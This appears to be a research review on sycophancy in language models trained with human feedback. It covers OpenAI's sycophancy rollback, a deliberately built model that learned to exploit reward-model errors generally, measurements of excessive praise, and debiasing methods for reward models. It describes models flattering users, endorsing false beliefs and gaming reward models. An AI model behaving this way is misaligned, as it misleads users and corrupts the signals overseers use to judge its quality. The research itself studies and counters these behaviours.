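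OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

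Adding a reward signal can lead a model to agree with users more, even if the primary signal still favors correcting them. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing answers 1 point below corrections, and an added signal based on users' clicks scores them 1 point above. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.2 points lower overall. If its share drops to 40%, they score 0.2 points higher, and training will then make them more common. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

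The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval, which cannot show whether a reward measures quality or only approval. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

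OpenAI completed the release on April 25. Late on April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The case fits the theory of amplification and the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. It cannot confirm either, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI says the primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy, so the episode is not evidence that reward signals always encourage it. Clicks also differ from the comparisons that train a standard reward model, because a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, with no correction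 beside it.

### Can approval become a general aim?

A policy trained on approval could learn specific habits, such as praising the user's question, padding its answers or sounding sure. It could also learn a more general aim, to produce whatever it predicts the judge will reward. Cotra's warning about sycophants concerned the second possibility. The two are hard to tell apart during training because both earn high scores, but if the judge's tastes changed, only a policy with the general aim would adapt.

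Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately built a model that exploits reward models' errors. They invented 52 errors, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and chat logs that presented these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and left the other five out of this second stage.

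The finished model also exploited the five untrained errors much more often than before. This increase appeared only after the model had been rewarded for exploiting the other errors, not after it had only read the documents. The model also responded to new errors it learned about during a conversation. If one of several news articles in the prompt reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model was more likely to put a pointless code block into its answer to an unrelated question. Articles about the preferences of other judges, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so the model had not simply become more suggestible.

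In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found the same spread to untrained errors in Llama 3.3 70B after using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on the better answers alone did not produce this spread.

These experiments show that a general aim of this kind can form, but the researchers induced it deliberately. They wrote consistent descriptions of the errors and rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them. Marks and colleagues found much lower rates of such behaviour without the descriptions. Ordinary training provides no organised list of a reward model's errors, although the text that language models learn from includes research papers about real ones. Neither experiment tested whether that is enough for the aim to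 form unintentionally.

In this research, an "aim" is a consistent pattern of behaviour that extends to situations outside training. A model can have such an aim without wanting approval in the way a person might.

### Excessive praise in 2026

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often current models praise people more than they deserve. Counting compliments would not be enough, because "Great job!" may suit a five-year-old who has solved a sum but not an engineer who has solved the same one. The researchers therefore estimated how much praise each situation warranted, from the quality of the user's contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. They treated only the surplus as excessive:

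excess = max(0, praise given − praise warranted).

A language model identified and graded the praise in each answer. The researchers set the formula's parameters using their own judgements of 1,000 answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its answers about moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 in 53.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. Claude did so in only 1.3% of its answers about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. The models often described ordinary contributions as unusually insightful or nuanced. In one case, Claude praised the "contemplative quality" of the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which the researchers had included because it sounds deep but means very little.

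The amount of praise also depended only weakly on how much users deserved. From the tenth of conversations that warranted the least praise to the tenth that warranted the most, the average amount warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's average praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Adding "What do you think?" to a message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise, from 7.1% to 15.2%.

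The percentages depend on a debatable standard for excessive praise. When the researchers judged answers themselves, they found excessive praise in 29.6% of Claude's answers on moral reasoning and 3.8% of those on economics, a smaller gap than before. Two experienced schoolteachers who applied their own standards agreed only moderately with each other and somewhat less with the researchers.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether reward models caused the gap. They did not compare the same models before and after training against a reward model, or examine the rewards. Reward models could have contributed, because raters can check an answer in chemistry, whereas pleasant wording can more easily sway their view of a moral argument. The gap could also have other causes. The economics and chemistry questions had right answers, which makes it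 easier both to give accurate feedback and to define how much praise a contribution warrants. People may also write more compliments when they discuss moral views, and a language model could learn that habit by imitation.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models whose stages are published. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, while training on preferences added little or nothing. In a test with mathematical and medical questions, SmolLM3's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.5% to 53.4% during supervised fine-tuning, although the original pretrained model had scored even higher. In a second test, preference training left SmolLM3's rate unchanged and raised that of another model, OLMo 3, by only 2.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase on that test, 11.7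 points, came in a final stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

Other evidence suggests that preference training plays a larger role. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users emerged during training on preference pairs. Training it to imitate only the chosen answers produced less than half the increase, so the contrast with rejected answers evidently mattered. Yet the paper traces the tendency to a teacher model, and removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. A model can therefore become more sycophantic from pairs that do not obviously reward sycophancy. The two papers used different tests, which may partly explain why they disagree about OLMo 3.

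*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at the same stage of training.

The preference training stages in these open models mostly used methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, so they do not directly test the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. Researchers could test it directly by training the same starting model against two reward models that differ only in how they score praise, then counting the undeserved compliments each resulting policy gives.

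## Which changes make a reward model track quality more closely?

Developers can change the ratings, correct the score afterwards, or stop relying on raters' judgement. Most of the remedies researchers have tested reduce the effect of one known feature, such as length, on the score. That can bring scores closer to quality, but the rest of the score still depends on raters' approval. Replacing approval requires information about quality from another source, such as a reference answer or a decision about which beliefs are false.

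### Adding pairs that penalise a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models' bias toward jargon, vagueness and similar features by adding to the models' training data. For each feature, they looked for pairs of answers that both lacked it and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the original labels, so the answer with the feature was always the rejected one. They then mixed the new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further.

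Across the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell for vagueness (by 22.8 points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4), but rose for lists (4.7) and sycophancy (3.8).

The rise for sycophancy is an overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people did and the new pairs widened the gap. But this test treats the majority's choice as correct, so it measures how well a reward model tracks approval. Calling a question insightful does not make the answer more accurate, so a reward model that favours such praise less often than people do may track the described quality more closely.

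The new pairs keep the raters' original choices, including their mistakes. If raters chose a plain correction about antibiotics over a plain false answer, the method adds flattery to the false answer and produces a useful mixed pair. If they chose the false answer, the method adds flattery to the correction and trains the reward model to reject it. In both cases the reward model learns to score flattery lower, but it learns nothing new about antibiotics.

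### Discounting choices that look mistaken

Another approach gives less weight to choices that probably reflect an error of judgement. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested it on well-known reasoning errors. In one example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

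The researchers had a language model estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflected such an error. They turned this estimate into a weight w between 0 and 1 and put the weight into the usual formula:

w = σ(k · (θ − D)),  P(A chosen over B) = σ(w · (r(A) − r(B))).

Here θ is the value of D at which the weight drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. When w is close to 0, the formula gives a probability near 50% whatever the scores, so the choice has little influence on them. Suppose three raters pick a wrong answer and one picks the right one. With equal weights, the right answer scores about 1.1 points lower than the wrong one. If the mistaken choices each have a weight of 0.1 and the correct choice has a weight of 0.9, the right answer scores about 1.7 points higher.

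Horter and colleagues simulated ratings in which the wrong answer won three times out of four. Training a language model against the ordinary reward model reduced its share of right answers from 42.4% to 1.8%. With the adjusted weights, the share after training was 67.6%.

Unlike removing a surface feature, this method can overrule a majority of raters, but it needs information from outside the ratings to identify which choices are mistaken. The researchers used questions with known answers to set k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each type of error to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. Accuracy rose by over 80 points on types of error the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most on those where it did little better than chance. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumption about which choices count as mistakes.

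Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to judge that people did not mean what they chose risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented errors. That defence works for the Linda problem and would work for a false belief about antibiotics, but it is weaker for a rater who likes reassurance, because liking reassurance is not a mistake in reasoning.

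### Changing who rates and what they see

Developers could also collect better ratings. If raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's belief, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, having people rate answers to prompts they did not write would help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and reweighting the data so that rewards for agreement are not concentrated in cases where users need correction. They did not train reward models on data collected or reweighted this way.

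When only one of two answers wrongly agreed with the user, HH-RLHF's raters picked it more often than not. Giving all such pairs more weight would therefore teach the reward model to favour wrong agreement more strongly. To weaken that preference, developers would have to identify the pairs in which raters rejected wrong agreement and give those more weight than the rest.

Developers can tell raters to put correctness first and give them what they need to judge it. In an audit described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in a technical subject compared two answers while looking at a reference answer. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied. They could also declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. Without those options, a rater facing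 two equally correct answers has to choose based on something else, such as tone, which the reward model may then learn to reward.

A reference answer would help raters who believe antibiotics kill viruses. If it raised the share who pick the correction from 40% to 85%, the correction's score would go from about 0.4 points below that of the answer agreeing with them to about 1.7 points above. The reward model would learn from better labels, but it would still have to learn to recognise correct answers to questions it has not seen, normally without a reference.

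Adding a second rater to check the first helps less when both tend to make the same errors. If two raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree. *JABER* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who prefers the longer of two answers and a checker who approves the choice for the same reason. Its method therefore jointly estimates whether the label is correct and whether the two judges share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that people who work under the same conditions may share such a bias too.

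Raters could also wait to rate an answer until they have seen its results. This should help when the result is clear, as when a program crashes or a tax estimate proves wrong. It would not help much with the cold, because colds go away by themselves. A user who took the leftover antibiotics would probably recover within days and rate the bad advice highly. Users also see only the results of the advice they followed, so they can't compare them with the results the other answer would have had.

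### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training and leaving the ratings unchanged. They want a policy that endorses users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Many policies meet this condition, so they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce. This keeps as much as possible of what the policy learns from the reward.

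The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y).

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and the penalty applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false. The size of λ follows from how training reweights answers. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

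λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed.

In the earlier case, a few charming answers that agree with the user outscore every correction. Training at β = 1 lowered agreement, so the penalty λ is zero. Training at β = 2 raised agreement from 20% to 42%, and a penalty of about 0.53 brings it back to 20%. The right penalty therefore depends on how hard developers train as well as on the reward model. The penalty also doesn't change how the agreeing answers rank against each other. After training, about 95% of them are charming, so users hear false agreement as often as before but in a more appealing form.

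Some sycophancy is present before reinforcement learning begins, and pushing agreement below the starting model's level would require a larger penalty. Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps agreement from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts.

The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. An answer can endorse a belief without stating it, for example by saying "Plenty of people feel better after a few days on antibiotics." A detector may treat that as neutral, and training would then make such answers more common because they would be rewarded for agreeing without being penalised. The penalty also removes raters' preference for agreement only where developers already know which beliefs are false. Otherwise, they will penalise answers for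 agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal representation of them. They then scaled the probe's output so that it typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward between answers to the same prompt, and subtracted it from the reward.

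To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often each stated opinion made the feedback more positive than it was with no opinion, and the researchers subtracted the rate for disliking from the rate for liking. When they used the ordinary reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, this difference grew as the number of answers increased, but it shrank when they used the reward model with the penalty.

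The experiment shows that a reward model can contain a usable signal of sycophancy even when its score favours sycophantic answers. It does not show that the feedback became more accurate, because a model that praised every poem equally, whatever the user thought of it, would show no difference. Selecting from 32 answers is also a mild test of the probe. Reinforcement learning optimises much more strongly for high scores and could produce flattery that the probe misses, and Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle.

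### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues remove information about a feature before the reward model calculates its score, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. They find the direction for length by comparing padded and concise versions of correct solutions, scale it to length 1 and call it p. For each new answer with representation h, they calculate

h′ = h − (p · h) p,

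and pass h′ to the final layer instead of h. The term p · h measures how far the representation points in the direction of p, so subtracting it leaves nothing in that direction. The reward model needs no retraining.

The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems on which a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, before and after the change.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
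|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Three of the newer reward models became clearly better at recognising padded correct solutions. DeBERTa's earlier score of 83.7% had come from favouring long answers, and without that bias it did no better than chance. Removing a bias helps a reward model track quality only if the model has already learned something about quality.

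The method also worked for expressions of doubt. Before the change, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the reward model. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. When the reward models had ranked the options correctly, they still mostly scored a direct answer higher than a hedged one, but when they had ranked them wrongly, they now tended to score the hedged answer higher.

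These gains came with little loss elsewhere. When the researchers removed several directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical benefit was small, at least for length. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had ranked the right answer first. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model. In its Llama model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, so that model's response to confidence had evidently been partly justified.

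The biases towards agreement and towards particular language models' styles persisted. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction from Skywork's larger Qwen model cut the rate at which it followed users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also cut the rate at which the model accepted a correct suggestion from 57.0% to 16.8%. In AllenAI's model, the same treatment increased agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

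Other methods also start with a list of features. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the final layer's weights, for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures its targets by counting characters, line breaks or exclamation marks. Such counts cannot show whether agreeing with the user is a fault, because that depends on whether the user is right.

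### Separating causes from side effects

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without such a list. Their reward model splits its representation of an answer into two parts and scores the answer using only one. Training pushes that part to predict raters' choices from as little information as possible, and the other part to contain nothing that helps predict them. The researchers call the first part "causal" and expect the second to absorb features such as length and sycophancy.

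But a feature is causal by this definition if it helps explain what raters choose. If raters pick the warm agreement about antibiotics because it is warm, warmth belongs in the part that determines the score. So the method is designed to keep whatever wins approval, though it might remove surface features that merely accompany it.

In the paper's sycophancy test, Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the altered data. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on the original data. For the new method, the difference was 1.7 points. This test does not examine approval either, because the raters made their choices before anyone added the phrase, and the phrase does not express agreement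 with any belief.

It is also unclear why the method resisted the phrase. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was chosen about 94% of the time, so the phrase strongly predicted the recorded choice. Nothing in the training objective marks it as unwanted. Perhaps compressing the representation made the reward model rely less on the phrase.

The results in mathematics are stronger evidence about quality, because the researchers compared the trained policies' final answers with known solutions. On two familiar sets of problems, policies trained against the new reward model answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for those trained against an ordinary one. In conversation, where there are no known solutions to check against, the researchers measured how well the reward model predicted raters' choices and which policy's answers another language model preferred.

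A simulation can define quality without relying on anyone's approval. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 random features. A biased teacher uses slightly different weights, and the researchers control the size of the difference, so they can calculate exactly how far the teacher departs from quality. Nobody has a list of true weights for medical advice or a poem, so someone has to supply judgements that the developers are willing to trust.

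### Replacing raters with a written description

A developer could write criteria for a good answer and have an LLM judge apply them, so that the reward no longer depends on raters' choices. A judge with accurate information about antibiotics would not repeat the raters' error, and the developer can read and revise the criteria. But LLM judges have their own biases, including the strong bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

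The description itself can also reward agreement. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They started with about 3,600 values observed in conversations with an AI assistant. A language model estimated how risky each value was and then, for 200 of them, predicted which answer a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 test conversations. The researchers chose the final 20 from the values most closely tied to the sycophantic answer.

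Each value had two rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, was trained separately with each rubric, while a larger model used that rubric to score every answer from 1 to 5. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to pursue the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained to pursue the opposites. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 at the end, when it was still growing.

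The gap ran in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. A policy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasising the values accounted for about two of the three points and emphasising their opposites for about one. The opposite rubrics mostly rewarded accuracy and willingness to correct the user.

The researchers chose these values to produce an effect, so the result does not show how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as clinical precision or realistic expectations, reduced it.

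The rubrics explain much of this. Claude Opus wrote them from a request that did not mention sycophancy, yet many explicitly rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that validate users' views and penalises those that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A judge that applied either rubric faithfully would score the warm agreement about antibiotics above the correction.

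"Supportive" is a favourable word, so it is easy to accept as a goal before anyone has said what it requires. Whoever turns it into criteria then decides which behaviour is praised, much as in Stevenson's persuasive definitions. Here a language model defined it as agreement. A different definition, such as acknowledging the user's discomfort and explaining what might relieve it, would favour a kind correction. If the rubric leaves the word undefined, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, which may also associate support with agreement.

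Developers can reduce this risk by writing criteria that someone could check without sharing the attitude, such as "says that antibiotics do not act on viruses". This works well for facts but is harder for words such as "cruel" or "kind", because it may be impossible to separate what they describe from the judgment they express.

Detailed criteria can also miss quality that people notice when they compare whole answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged pairs of outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. They identified the better output more reliably, and in less time, by simply comparing the two than by using rubrics written by experts. The two outputs tied on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. A rubric may therefore exclude some of the raters' bias but also some of what they correctly perceived.

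### Checking correctness automatically

When a program sets the reward by comparing only the final number with a known solution, a model gains nothing from a pleasing style or from agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Approval can influence the reward only if the check is badly chosen, like the two easy programming tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A check that compares only final numbers does not show whether the explanation is sound or suits the person who asked. Rewarding correct mathematics also does not ensure that a model will avoid sycophancy on other subjects. On one test, OLMo 3's sycophancy rose most during a training stage that used such rewards.

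Most advice can only partly be checked. Whether antibiotics kill viruses has a known answer, but the policy replies in ordinary language, so something has to interpret the reply. This is usually an LLM judge with a reference answer. The reference answer makes the judge's task easier but does not remove its biases. There is no reference answer for how much to reassure the user, or whether to correct a belief they mentioned only in passing.

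Developers can combine the two kinds of signal by giving an answer credit for warmth only if it passes the factual check. A kind correction would then score higher than a curt one, and the warm agreement would earn nothing. The policy could still learn to give warm answers that pass the check but mislead the user in some other way. For example, it could write that antibiotics do not kill viruses and then add that finishing the packet can't do any harm. This answer would pass if the check covered only the first claim.
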